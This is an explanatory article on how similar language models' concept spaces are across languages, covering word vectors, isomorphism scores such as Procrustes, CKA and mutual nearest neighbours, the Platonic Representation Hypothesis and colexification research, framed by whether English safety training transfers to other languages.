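# How alike concept spaces are across languages, and whether AI safety training transfers between them

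## Background: word vectors, language models and the argument for transfer

A concept space represents meanings as points, with similar meanings close together. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn concept spaces from text, and these spaces are often similar across languages. For example, *dog* is near *cat* in English, just as *perro* is near *gato* in Spanish. The degree of similarity matters for safety, because developers teach models to refuse harmful requests mostly with English examples, yet people use the same models in dozens of other languages. If the spaces match closely enough, training a model to refuse harmful requests in English may also make it refuse them in Swahili.

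### How a word gets a vector

The idea that a word's meaning can be inferred from the words around it dates from the 1950s. The linguists Martin Joos, Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth noticed that synonyms such as *oculist* and *eye-doctor* appear near the same words (*eye*, *examined*), and Harris proposed that the difference in meaning between two words roughly matches the difference in the words around them. Linguists call this the distributional hypothesis. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Distributional Semantics* links it to Wittgenstein's view that the meaning of a word is its use. In the same decade, the psychologist Charles Osgood described each word by three ratings, for pleasantness, intensity of emotion and degree of control, which made it a point in three-dimensional space. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025) presents modern word vectors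 as a combination of the two ideas, in which each word is a point and the words near it in text determine where the point lies.

Their example is *ongchoi*. A reader who has never met the word, but who sees that ongchoi is delicious sautéed with garlic and superb over rice, will guess that it is a leafy green, because spinach and chard keep the same company. (It is water spinach.) A computer can make a similar guess by counting. It goes through a large body of text, looks at the four words on either side of each occurrence of *cherry*, and tallies them. From Wikipedia, Jurafsky and Martin give these counts for three of the many possible neighbours:

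| | pie | data | computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| strawberry | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

Each row is a vector, which is simply a list of numbers, and so it marks a point in a space with one dimension per neighbour. An embedding is the vector by which a model represents a word or a longer text. The usual measure of nearness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

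cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

The dot product v · w multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results; |v| is the length of v. Vectors that point the same way have a cosine of 1, and vectors at right angles have a cosine of 0. On the three counts above, *digital* and *information* have a cosine of .996, while *cherry* and *information* have a cosine of .018. Dividing by the lengths stops common words from looking similar to everything just because their counts are large. For example, *cherry* occurs near *pie* seven times as often as *strawberry* does, but the cosine between their vectors is still above .999.

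Later programs dispense with the table of counts. One of them, word2vec, learns short vectors, of between 50 and 1,000 numbers, by a guessing task. It starts every word at a random point. On reaching the phrase "tablespoon of apricot jam" it moves the vectors for *apricot* and *jam* towards each other, and it moves *apricot* away from a few words drawn at random, such as *Tolstoy*. The program estimates the probability that a word c is a real neighbour of a word w as

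P(+ | w, c) = 1 / (1 + e^(−c · w))

and each adjustment raises this number for real neighbours and lowers it for the random ones. (Strictly, each word has two vectors, one for its role as the target and one for its role as a neighbour.) Words with the same neighbours feel the same pulls, so they end up close together even if they seldom occur side by side. That is why nearness comes to track meaning.

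The formula contains the vectors only through their dot products, which don't change when all the vectors are rotated together. The training text therefore determines the points' relative positions but not the direction of the axes. Two runs of word2vec on the same English text, from different random starts, can produce spaces with nearly the same shape but quite different coordinates.

Nearness is also a rougher guide to meaning than the fruit example suggests. Nearby words can be related without being similar in meaning, as *coffee* and *cup* are. Jurafsky and Martin report that when word2vec uses only the two words on each side as context, the nearest words to *Hogwarts* are other fictional schools, such as *Sunnydale*. With five words on each side, they are *Dumbledore* and other words from the Harry Potter books. A concept space therefore depends on how it was built, and a comparison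 between languages is fair only if their spaces were built the same way.

### From words to sentences

word2vec gives *mouse* a single vector, whether the text concerns rodents or computers. Language models get past this limit. In the technical sense, a language model is a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word: in an illustration by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), from a later draft of the textbook, "so long and thanks for" gives *all* a probability of .44 and *the* .33. Large language models mostly use a design called the transformer. It starts with a fixed embedding for each token, meaning a word or a piece of one, and then revises that embedding through a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more.

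The revision works mainly by attention, a step that brings in information from the surrounding text. In simplified form, the model computes for the token at position i

a_i = Σ α_ij x_j, summed over all positions j up to i,

where x_j is the current vector of token j and the weight α_ij is larger the more token j bears on token i. The model adds the result to the vector already there. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the need for this with two sentences: the chicken didn't cross the road because it was too *tired*, or because it was too *wide*. At the word *it*, a model that reads from left to right has not yet reached the word that settles the matter, so the vector for *it* should draw on both *chicken* and *road*. The vector at the final word can draw on the whole sentence.

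A hidden state is the vector that a language model computes for a piece of text at one of its layers. To represent a whole sentence as one point, researchers commonly take the hidden state at its last token or average the hidden states of all its tokens. A question about how to pick a lock then has a position, just as *cherry* had, and so does its Spanish translation. Each layer has its own space, so two languages could match at one layer and differ at another. Languages also differ in how their text is split into tokens. Developers build the token list from mostly English text, so English tokens are mostly whole words. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a 12-word German title breaks into 27 tokens, and the model has to assemble the meaning of the split words from their pieces.

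### Pretraining and safety training

A model acquires most of its concept space in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token across billions of tokens of text. Nobody has to label the text, since the right answer is always the token that comes next. For open models, the main source of text is Common Crawl, a nonprofit's series of web snapshots.

After pretraining alone, a language model continues text, often without doing what the user wanted. When users asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced a similar instruction about gravity instead. Developers therefore use instruction tuning, which trains the model on instructions paired with good responses. Some of those responses are refusals. One published example pairs a request for someone's social security number with a reply that declines and explains why. A further stage, preference alignment,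 uses two responses to each prompt and trains the model to make the better one more probable. In one example, a parent going to the cinema asks the model to pose as them and chat with their daughter at home. The preferred response declines, while the other asks for the daughter's name.

Safety training here means whatever part of this later training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and behave as intended. Most of it is in English, as far as public records show. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets (78.5%) were exclusively in English. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from the main computational linguistics venues. They counted six safety papers on English alone and one that covered any other language in 2020, compared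 with 118 and 35 in 2024. Chinese, the second most studied language, received about a tenth as much attention as English. They also examined 24 highly ranked models whose developers had published a system report. Of these, 20 supported many languages, and developers reported multilingual safety training and adversarial testing for five.

Companies may have done work they did not report, and those counts are now more than a year old. But in October 2026, *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) still described safety training as heavily focused on English, and open multilingual datasets as often small or lacking coverage of region-specific harms. It contributed a dataset in 60 languages. Part of the reason for the focus on English is that researchers designed most safety methods for English, and these methods need large sets of labelled examples, which most languages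 do not have (*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, 2026).

### High-resource and low-resource languages

Languages are called high-resource or low-resource according to how much text is available for training. English accounted for 40.6% of the pages in Common Crawl's July 2026 snapshot, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026), but only 18.5% of the world's speakers, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026). The second paper puts Chinese at 14.3% of speakers and 5.6% of pages. Tagalog has roughly 80 million speakers but, according to *M-GATE* (2026), makes up 0.010% of Common Crawl, because so much of the Philippine web is in English.

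Studies define high-, medium- and low-resource languages differently. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) classifies languages by their share of Common Crawl. Languages above 1% are high-resource (German, Chinese, Vietnamese), those from 0.1% to 1% are medium (Arabic, Korean, Hindi, Bengali), and those below 0.1% are low (Tamil, Urdu, Swahili, Javanese). But MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts that the same paper uses, classifies Bengali as low-resource. An older six-class scheme by Joshi and colleagues puts Arabic in the top class with English. A claim such as "safety training transfers to high-resource languages" therefore means little without a list of the languages.

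The label "low-resource" is even looser. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, found that researchers had applied it, or a similar term, to 1,073 languages, with anywhere from a few hundred speakers to over a billion. They scored 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on the availability of text collections, models, tests, grammars, dictionaries and translated texts. Of these, 73.6% scored below 10, and more than half of that group scored zero. Safety researchers often use Swahili and Bengali to represent low-resource languages, but both are well resourced compared with most of the world's languages.

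Mortazavi and colleagues add that the label covers different kinds of shortage. Persian has plenty of raw text, including one collection of 72.9 billion tokens, but few of the preference judgements that the later stages of training require. Transfer would be most useful in this situation, where a model has enough Persian text to form a good concept space but very little Persian safety data.

### The argument for transfer

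The hope that English safety training will do for other languages rests on an argument with six premises:

1. Human languages divide up meaning alike.
2. Models trained on text reproduce this likeness, so the spaces they learn from different languages have nearly the same shape.
3. Inside one multilingual model, languages also share coordinates: translations lie along the same directions.
4. Harmfulness is among the shared concepts.
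5. Safety training ties the model's behaviour to that concept and not to English wording.
6. The conduct that people want from a model in English is also the conduct they want in other languages.

If all six premises hold, safety training in English produces the right conduct in every language. Premises 4 and 5 are together close to the assumption that there is what *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) calls a "universal, language-agnostic harm manifold", roughly one region of the space that represents harm in every language.

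The first two premises serve only as reasons to expect the third, which could be true without them. A single model trained on many languages at once, including translations between them, might represent those languages similarly even where separately trained spaces would not match. All six premises can be true to different degrees, and any of them might hold between English and Spanish but fail between English and Javanese.

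Each step of the argument can fail even if the earlier steps hold. Russian speakers use one everyday word, *ruka*, where English speakers choose between *hand* and *arm*, and enough differences of that kind would make premise 1 false. Models learn from text, which is an uneven record of what people think. If most of the writing in a language is scripture, the word for *bread* will appear near different words than it does in English recipes, and if there is hardly any writing, the vectors will be mostly noise. In either case, premise 2 would be false even if speakers of all languages divided the world into similar concepts.

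Premise 2 does not mathematically imply premise 3. Two languages' spaces share a geometry, or are approximately isomorphic, when translations stand in nearly the same relations to their neighbours in both spaces. Suppose the hidden state of an English request is x and that of its translation is Rx, where R is the same rotation for every request. All distances and angles agree between the two languages, so the geometry is shared perfectly. Suppose also that the model has learned in English to refuse whenever w · x is above one half, where w is the direction (1, 0). A harmful English request at (1, 0) scores 1, and the model refuses it. If R is a quarter turn, the translation is at (0, 1) and scores 0, so the model answers it. Turning w by the same amount would make the rule work for the translation, but training on English alone provides no training signal for that change. An English rule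 can work unchanged in another language only if the two languages share coordinates, at least along the direction that the rule uses.

Two languages might share coordinates for animals, numbers and food, but not for harm. Harmfulness depends more on the whole request than on single words. For example, *kill* is harmless in a question about a frozen computer program but alarming in one about a neighbour. A model trained on a great deal of English text about crime and abuse might distinguish such cases precisely in English but only roughly in Javanese, which would make premise 4 false.

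Premise 5 can fail even if the model has the right concept. Suppose that in one training example a user asks how to embezzle money and the model declines. The model could be following the rule "refuse harmful requests" or the rule "refuse harmful requests in English", or it could merely be reacting to the word *embezzle*. If every training example is in English, the first two rules fit all of them equally well, and only experiments in other languages can show which one the model has acquired.

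The last premise concerns values rather than geometry. Jurafsky and Martin observe that making models act on human needs and values leaves open whose needs and values those are. Perfect transfer would apply one answer in every language, including in places where it is wrong. Yong and colleagues give the example of *banana*, which in South-East Asia is an insult for people of Asian descent accused of giving up their own culture for a Western one. A model that took the word to mean a fruit in every language would be consistent but would miss the insult. They also mention a Chinese vulgarity that can be used to praise someone with remarkable talent. A filter carried over from English could wrongly block that compliment.

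## What it means for two concept spaces to be isomorphic, and how it is measured

Premise 2 of the argument for transfer is that the spaces models learn from different languages have nearly the same shape. Researchers call spaces of the same shape isomorphic, but they define the word in several ways, some much stricter than others, and use several scores to measure how nearly two spaces meet these definitions. Two languages can do well on one score and badly on another, so a claim that their spaces are isomorphic means little unless the definition is given.

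### Graph isomorphism, isometry and linear maps

One definition comes from graph theory. A graph is a set of points with links between some of them, and a researcher can turn a concept space into a graph by linking each word to its nearest neighbours. Two graphs G and H are isomorphic if some one-to-one matching f pairs up their points so that u and v are linked in G exactly when f(u) and f(v) are linked in H. The lengths of the links don't matter. The matching also doesn't have to follow the dictionary, so f could pair *dog* with the Spanish word for *tax* as long as it preserves every link.

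An isometry is a stricter kind of matching that preserves every distance, so that d(f(x), f(y)) = d(x, y) for every pair of points. If both sets of points have their average at zero, an isometry between them is always a rotation or a reflection (an "orthogonal" map). Isometric spaces have isomorphic graphs, because equal distances give equal neighbours, but spaces with isomorphic graphs need not be isometric. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Are Girls Neko or Shōjo?*, give an example from word vectors trained on Wikipedia. The nearest neighbour of *girl* in English is *boy*, and the nearest neighbour of *shōjo* ("girl") in Japanese also means "boy", but the cosine similarity between the English words is very different from that between the Japanese words.

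Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard (2020), in *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?*, use the word more loosely, counting two spaces as isomorphic if a linear map carries one onto the other. Linear maps include rotations, but they can also stretch a space in one direction and squeeze it in another, which changes distances and sometimes neighbours.

Real languages do not pass the exact tests. A single misplaced link breaks a graph isomorphism, and *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić, 2018) found that even English and German fail on their ten most common nouns. Researchers therefore usually claim approximate isomorphism, which means that the links in two graphs match once a few words are removed, or that the distances in two spaces agree to within some margin. Neither definition specifies how many words or how wide a margin, so the scores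 described below measure how close two spaces are to isomorphic.

### Shared geometry without shared coordinates

A small invented example shows what all these definitions leave out. Suppose a space has only two dimensions and every word lies on a circle around zero, so its angle gives its position. English *dog* is at 0 degrees, *cat* at 20, *bread* at 90 and *tax* at 200. In Spanish, *perro* is at 50, *gato* at 70, *pan* at 140 and *impuesto* at 250.

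*Dog* and *cat* are 20 degrees apart (cosine .94), and so are *perro* and *gato*. *Bread* and *tax* are 110 degrees apart (cosine −.34), and so are *pan* and *impuesto*. The Spanish words are the English ones rotated by 50 degrees, so the cosines of all six word pairs match and the two spaces have exactly the same geometry.

In this example, an animal detector trained on English points at 0 degrees. It computes the cosine between that direction and a word's vector, and fires when the cosine is above .8. *Dog* scores 1.0 and *cat* .94, so the detector fires on both. *Perro* scores only .64 and *gato* .34, so it misses both Spanish words. The two languages do not share coordinates, but comparing cosines within each language cannot reveal this. Any score built only from the dot products or distances within each language is perfect for a rotated copy.

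Coordinates can be partly mismatched. With a threshold of .3, the same detector would fire on *perro* and *gato* but still not on *pan* or *impuesto*, so a 50-degree rotation weakens the English rule without destroying it. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a rotation can also leave some directions unchanged. A detector pointing along one of those would work equally well in both languages, even if nearly everything else had moved.

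Researchers therefore have to test separately whether two languages share coordinates. They can take the cosine between the vectors for each word and its translation (.64 for all four words here), or fit a detector in one language and apply it unchanged in the other. These tests make sense only within a single model, because separately trained models have no common axes.

### The Procrustes rotation

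If two spaces share a geometry, there is a rotation or reflection that lines them up, and a list of known translations is enough to find it. Put the English vectors in the columns of a matrix X and their translations in the same order in the columns of Y. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the orthogonal matrix W that makes

‖WX − Y‖

as small as possible, where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the entries of M. (Procrustes was a bandit in Greek myth who stretched or cut his guests to fit a bed.) As Søgaard and colleagues set it out, the solution takes one step:

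W = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of YXᵀ.

The singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a rotation or reflection (Vᵀ), a stretch along the axes (Σ), and another rotation or reflection (U). The solution keeps U and Vᵀ and drops the stretch. Because W does not change lengths, the only term in the expanded square of ‖WX − Y‖ that depends on W is −2 times the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of WᵀYXᵀ. Substituting UΣVᵀ for YXᵀ shows that this trace equals the trace of Σ(VᵀWᵀU). VᵀWᵀU is orthogonal, so none of its diagonal entries can exceed 1, and the trace is largest when VᵀWᵀU is the identity, which happens when W = UVᵀ.

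For the four words, the formula gives a rotation of exactly 50 degrees, which puts every English word on its translation. If Spanish text had put *pan* at 200 degrees instead of 140, no rotation would fit all four words, and the best compromise would be about 64 degrees. That would put *dog* at 64 degrees, closer to *gato* at 70 than to *perro* at 50, so a search for the nearest Spanish word would mistranslate *dog* as *gato* ("cat"), even though only the word for bread is out of place.

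Zhang and colleagues point out that a rotation can map one language's word vectors exactly onto another's only if each word's vector is as long as its translation's and the average vectors of the two languages are equally long, because rotation preserves length. Raw word vectors often violate both conditions. The team therefore rescales every vector to length 1 and subtracts the average, repeating both steps because each slightly undoes the other. When the rotation was fitted on 5,000 English words and their translations, this preparation raised the accuracy of word translation from 1.7% to 44.3% for English–Japanese and from 81.4% to 81.5% for English–Spanish. Much of the apparent mismatch with Japanese came from how the vectors were prepared rather than how the meanings were arranged.

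### Scores that need no dictionary

Søgaard and colleagues proposed a score for comparing two graphs without knowing which word translates which. The adjacency matrix A of a graph has a 1 wherever a link joins two words, and the diagonal matrix D has the number of links at each word. Their difference, L = D − A, is the graph's Laplacian. Its eigenvalues, the factors by which L stretches certain special vectors, summarise the graph's overall structure. For example, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of separate pieces, and the eigenvalues add up to twice the number of links. The score, known as eigenvector similarity, is

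Δ = Σ (λ₁ᵢ − λ₂ᵢ)², summed over the k largest eigenvalues of each graph,

where k is just large enough for those eigenvalues to make up 90% of the total in one of the graphs (whichever needs fewer). Despite the name, a high Δ means that the graphs are unlike each other, and there is no upper limit.

A Δ of zero means that the graphs have the same leading eigenvalues. Isomorphic graphs always have the same eigenvalues, but so do some graphs that are not isomorphic, so a low Δ does not prove isomorphism. Δ also depends on how the vectors were made. *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2020) found that reducing the number of dimensions lowered Δ significantly, even though the languages and texts stayed the same.

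The Gromov–Hausdorff distance compares the points themselves. Start from the Hausdorff distance between two sets of points X and Y:

H(X, Y) = max { max over x of min over y of d(x, y), max over y of min over x of d(x, y) }

For each point, find the nearest point of the other set, then take the largest of these gaps. The Gromov–Hausdorff distance, as researchers on word vectors define it, is the smallest value that H can reach when one is free to rotate and reflect the sets:

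GH(X, Y) = min over isometries f and g of H(f(X), g(Y))

The Gromov-Hausdorff distance is a worst-case measure, so one stray word can determine its value. It is also too hard to compute exactly for thousands of words. *Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Semi-supervision in Non-Isometric Embedding Spaces* (Patra, Moniz and colleagues, 2019) computes a lower bound on it, using the 5,000 most frequent words in each language. A large lower bound shows that two spaces are far apart, but a small one does not show that they are close.

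The Gromov–Hausdorff distances nevertheless follow the family tree of languages fairly well: .17 for English and French, .18 for Russian and Ukrainian, .44 for English and Russian, .50 for English and Hindi, and .92 for English and Korean. Eigenvector similarity did worse on the same vectors. Russian and Ukrainian, which are close relatives, came out as the least alike of all ten pairs (16.4), and English and Korean as much more alike (6.6). Across the pairs with a test dictionary, the Gromov–Hausdorff distances also predicted the accuracy of four word-translation methods better, with absolute correlations of .73 to .87, against .49 to .61 for eigenvector similarity.

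### Scores that use known translations

With a dictionary, researchers can check whether each word stands in the same relations as its own translation. Relational similarity, or RSIM, is the simplest check. Vulić and colleagues devised it, drawing on the work of Zhang and colleagues. It takes a list of translation pairs, computes the cosine between every two words on the English side, does the same for their translations, and correlates the two lists:

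RSIM = correlation of cos(xᵢ, xⱼ) with cos(yᵢ, yⱼ), over all pairs of words i and j

Two isometric spaces have an RSIM of 1 if they differ only by a rotation about the origin. Spaces that are not isometric can also have an RSIM of 1, because correlation is unaffected by a constant shift or a change of scale. For example, RSIM would still be 1 if every cosine in Japanese were exactly half its English counterpart.

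Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, is a standard tool for comparing neural networks, and Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for that purpose. Let the rows of X and Y now be the items, with each column's average subtracted. The linear version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is the cosine between two lists of dot products, one for all pairs of items in the first space and one for the same pairs in the second. Because it compares relations between items, the spaces can have different numbers of dimensions. Rotating a space or enlarging it evenly doesn't change CKA, but stretching it in one direction does.

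Kornblith and colleagues argued that a similarity score should not ignore stretching. They proved that any score unaffected by every invertible linear map gives the same value to all spaces with at least as many dimensions as items, provided that the items span as many dimensions as possible. Hidden states often have several thousand dimensions, so such a score would be useless on a thousand prompts.

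CKA takes in every pair of items, however remote, and remote pairs may not matter much. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that the precise similarity between an orange and Bill Gates may not be critical. They preferred mutual nearest neighbours, which counts how many of an item's k nearest neighbours are the same in both spaces:

mKNN(X, Y) = average over items i of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

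Here N_X(i) is the set of the k items nearest to i in X. The score runs from 0 to 1. It depends only on which items are among the k nearest, not on their distances or order, and it does not measure how distant regions of the space lie relative to one another.

The table applies four of the scores to the four words on the circle. In the first column, the Spanish words are the English ones rotated by 50 degrees. In the second, *pan* has moved from 140 to 200 degrees. In the third, *pan* and *impuesto* have swapped places. Both graph-based scores use one nearest neighbour per word.

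| | Turned by 50° | *pan* moved | *pan* and *impuesto* swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvector similarity (0 is best) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| RSIM (1 is best) | 1.00 | .62 | .05 |
| Linear CKA (1 is best) | 1.00 | .84 | .64 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours (1 is best) | 1.00 | .75 | .50 |

The swap leaves eigenvector similarity at zero, and it would leave the Gromov–Hausdorff distance at zero too, because the set of Spanish points is unchanged. Only the scores that use a dictionary detect that two of the words are in the wrong places. Vulić and colleagues describe RSIM as correlating "sorted lists" of similarities. Sorting each list separately, from lowest to highest, would lose the match between word pairs and give an RSIM of .91 after the move and 1.00 after the swap. The animal detector from the earlier example fails on *perro* and *gato* in all three columns.

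Vulić and colleagues also caution that absolute scores for different pairs of languages are not directly comparable, so it is risky to use Patra and colleagues' figures to rank languages by their isomorphism with English. It is safer to follow how one pair's score changes as the training changes, provided the vectors are always prepared the same way. When Vulić and colleagues subtracted the average vector, the spaces looked slightly more alike overall, but the Gromov–Hausdorff distance got slightly worse in longer training runs.

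### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The boldest general argument that languages should share a geometry comes from research mostly on images. Huh and colleagues propose that neural networks trained on different data and for different tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They call this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and the networks recover the reality that casts them. If representations of pictures and sentences converge, representations of English and Spanish sentences should be even more likely to do so.

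They suggest three pressures towards convergence. A model that must do many tasks has fewer workable representations to choose from, a larger model is more likely to reach the best one, and neural networks tend to prefer simple solutions among those that fit. They also give a proof for an idealised world. Certain models that learn which observations occur together end up with vectors whose dot products satisfy

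f(a) · f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur near each other. The logarithm, known as pointwise mutual information, is positive when two things occur together more often than chance would predict. word2vec's guessing task belongs to the same family. Suppose that Spanish text were English text with each word replaced by one fixed Spanish word, and no two English words by the same one. All the probabilities would be equal, so all the dot products would be too. The two spaces would then be isometric, although the formula would leave each of them free to rotate.

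The proof requires that kind of one-to-one correspondence, which real languages lack. For example, Russian *ruka* covers both *hand* and *arm*. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the argument holds strictly only under this assumption. Where it fails, they expect agreement between two models to be limited by the information their inputs share and by each model's capacity.

Huh and colleagues compared language models with vision models on 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia. For each pair, they counted how many of the caption's ten nearest neighbours in the language model matched the image's ten nearest neighbours in the vision model. Language models that were better at predicting text matched the vision models more closely, and more detailed captions also improved the match. But the highest score was only .16, which means that on average fewer than two of the ten neighbours were the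 same. They leave open whether the gap between .16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference.

Critics have also attacked the claim as stated. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that the "statistical model of reality" is not itself a representation, so representations could not converge to it. It adds that the statistics are identical across pictures and text only because the proof assumes a one-to-one correspondence. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) formulates the hypothesis as convergence "up to some transform". This is a fairly strong claim about geometry if only rotations are allowed, but a much weaker one if any transform is. Neither version implies shared coordinates.

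### The dispute over what converges

Two studies from 2026 disagree about how much of the convergence is real. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that bigger models can look more alike for reasons unrelated to meaning. One reason is width, the number of dimensions in each vector. If two unrelated spaces each contain n items, represented by vectors of d random numbers, their linear CKA is roughly d / (n + d), which is about .89 for 1,024 items and 8,192 dimensions. Real hidden states are less evenly spread than random numbers, so their chance level is usually lower. For mutual nearest neighbours, the chance level is k / (n − 1) whatever the width, which is about .01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 items.

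The other reason is depth, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two models with 30 layers each give 900 comparisons, any of which could score high by chance, and deeper models give more.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling. They break the pairing between images and captions at random, recompute the whole analysis, including the choice of the best layers, and repeat this many times. If c is the level that only 5% of the shuffled results exceed, the calibrated score is

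(s − c) / (1 − c), or 0 if s is below c.

For example, a raw score of .6 with a chance level of .5 becomes .2.

Gröger and colleagues then reran the comparison of Huh and colleagues on 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before calibration, linear CKA rose with the capability of the language model, with a correlation of .86. Calibration reduced that correlation to .45. The correlation fell from .89 to .39 for a distance based on the Procrustes rotation, but stayed near .85 for mutual nearest neighbours. They concluded that models converge on local neighbourhoods, meaning which items are close to which, and that there is little evidence of convergence in global structure. Even locally, the models did not agree on the distances themselves. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one, since spaces with the same global geometry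 would also have the same neighbourhoods.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replied in September that this comparison mixes up two differences. Mutual nearest neighbours is local and checks only which items are related, while CKA is global and depends on numerical values. To compare local with global fairly, the paper introduced a global score that, like mutual nearest neighbours, checks only which items are related. The score builds a minimum spanning tree in each space, which is the set of n − 1 links with the smallest total length that connects all n items, and counts the links the two trees share.

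The tree score, calibrated in the same way, generally rose with model size across 204 pairs of vision and language models, as the neighbour score did. All 204 pairs were above chance on both. You and colleagues then gave less credit to shared links whose lengths differed. Under a tolerant setting, in which a link loses about 9% of its credit for a 10% difference in length, the scores kept 86% of their original value locally and 83% globally. Under a setting ten times as strict, they kept 39% and 35%, and under one ten times stricter again, about 6% each. Some drop was inevitable because the change can only reduce credit, so it is more informative that the rise with model size also flattened. You and colleagues conclude that relational structure converges at both scales and that exact distances converge much less.

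You et al. make a stronger case for poor agreement between distances than for global convergence. A minimum spanning tree includes the link from each item to its single nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. The tree score therefore partly measures local structure, which may help to explain its correlation of .968 with the neighbour score. You et al. accept that the tree captures only one form of global structure. The two teams agree on more than their papers' titles suggest, since both find that models share neighbours but not exact distances.

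Both studies compared language models from 2022 and 2023 with image models, with a further check on video, but neither compared one language with another. Two languages could well agree more closely than a caption and a photograph do. If the pattern held across languages, it would support only a weak form of premise 2. *Perro* would have the right neighbours, but the distances would be too uneven for a single rotation to map every English word exactly onto its translation.

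## Whether human languages divide up meaning alike

Premise 1 of the argument for transfer is that human languages divide up meaning alike. This is a claim about people and their vocabularies, so linguists can test it without a language model, although some of their evidence comes from word vectors. Its truth depends on whether it is about concepts or words.

### Concepts and words

People can have a concept without having a single word for it. Majid's *Mapping words reveals emotional diversity* gives the example of *awumbuk*, a word that the Baining of Papua New Guinea use for the listlessness hosts feel after overnight guests leave. English has no word for this, but English speakers can understand the definition. Kinship terms work similarly. English *grandfather* covers both a father's father and a mother's father, while some languages have a separate word for each. English speakers know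 the difference and can express it in two words.

Colour is a harder case, because some languages have one word for the whole range from green to blue, which linguists translate as "grue". Speakers of these languages can see that leaves and the sky differ in shade, but Majid doubts that they have separate concepts of green and blue, and thinks it simpler to say that they have one concept, grue. The same question arises for the Persian word *ænduh*, which covers both grief and regret. Some linguists would say that it has two meanings and others that it has a single, broader one, and a dictionary can't settle which of them is right.

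If premise 1 means that all languages divide meanings into words in the same way, these examples refute it. If it means only that people everywhere can understand the same concepts once someone explains them, it is much more plausible but predicts little about word vectors. A program like word2vec gives the Persian word *ænduh* one point, but gives its two English equivalents separate points. This mismatch matters less for whole sentences than for single words, because a Persian sentence can make clear which feeling the speaker means. Most research concerns a question between these extremes, namely how often unrelated languages group the same meanings together.

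### One word for several concepts

When one word expresses two concepts, linguists say it colexifies them. English *funny*, for example, colexifies "humorous" and "odd". The term applies whether the two meanings are related or share a word by accident. As *Advancing the Database of Cross-Linguistic Colexifications with New Workflows and Data* (2025) points out, related meanings often far outnumber accidental ones. Accidental colexifications are also unlikely to recur in unrelated languages, so the number of languages that colexify two concepts is a reasonable measure of how close people find them.

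Youn, Sutton and colleagues (2016), in *On the universal structure of human lexical semantics*, applied this measure to 81 languages chosen to represent the world's regions and language families. They started from 22 concepts in nature, such as *sun*, *moon*, *stone* and *lake*, looked up the words for each in bilingual dictionaries, and translated those words back. The Lakhota word *wí* means "sun", "moon" and "month", so it links those concepts. In Coast Tsimshian, a word for "sun" also means "heat". The combined network had three clusters with very few links between them. One contained water and other liquids, one contained stone, mountains and similar features, and the largest mixed earth, sky and units of time.

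To test whether different peoples share this structure, Youn and colleagues grouped the languages by continent, climate, whether their speakers live inland or on a coast, and whether they have a literary tradition. For each group, they built a tree that joins the closest concepts first. They compared the trees partly by taking every set of three concepts and checking whether two trees agreed on which two were closest. The trees for the Americas and Oceania disagreed on 56% of these sets. Chance alone would give about 67%, since there are three ways to choose the closest pair, and almost none of the trees with shuffled concepts agreed as closely as the real ones. The two regions therefore share some structure. They also differ no more than arbitrary groups of languages do, since the disagreement was similar when the team replaced them with random groups of the same sizes.

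This is weaker support for premise 1 than the word "universal" in the title suggests. The trees are more alike than chance would produce, but they still disagree on more than half of the sets. Some of that disagreement is probably noise, because even the American group had only 29 languages. The study also didn't rule out an effect of culture. Youn and colleagues conclude that any such effect is too weak for their data to establish.

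Later studies found both widespread and local patterns. Liang, Xu and Ran (2024), in *Shared structure of fundamental human experience revealed by polysemy network*, collected 11,841 senses of 60 basic concepts from dictionaries of 61 languages. The word for *foot* can also mean the leg or the sole in 32 of the languages, and the word for *head* can mean "top" in 18. But the word for *water* can mean "self-respect" in Arabic, and the word for *rain* can mean "year" in Thai and Lao. Liang, Xu and Ran conclude that the links are generally independent of any particular language. However, they left out meanings that require a specific cultural background, such as the Chinese use of "fire" for a health condition, which makes the vocabularies look more alike than they are.

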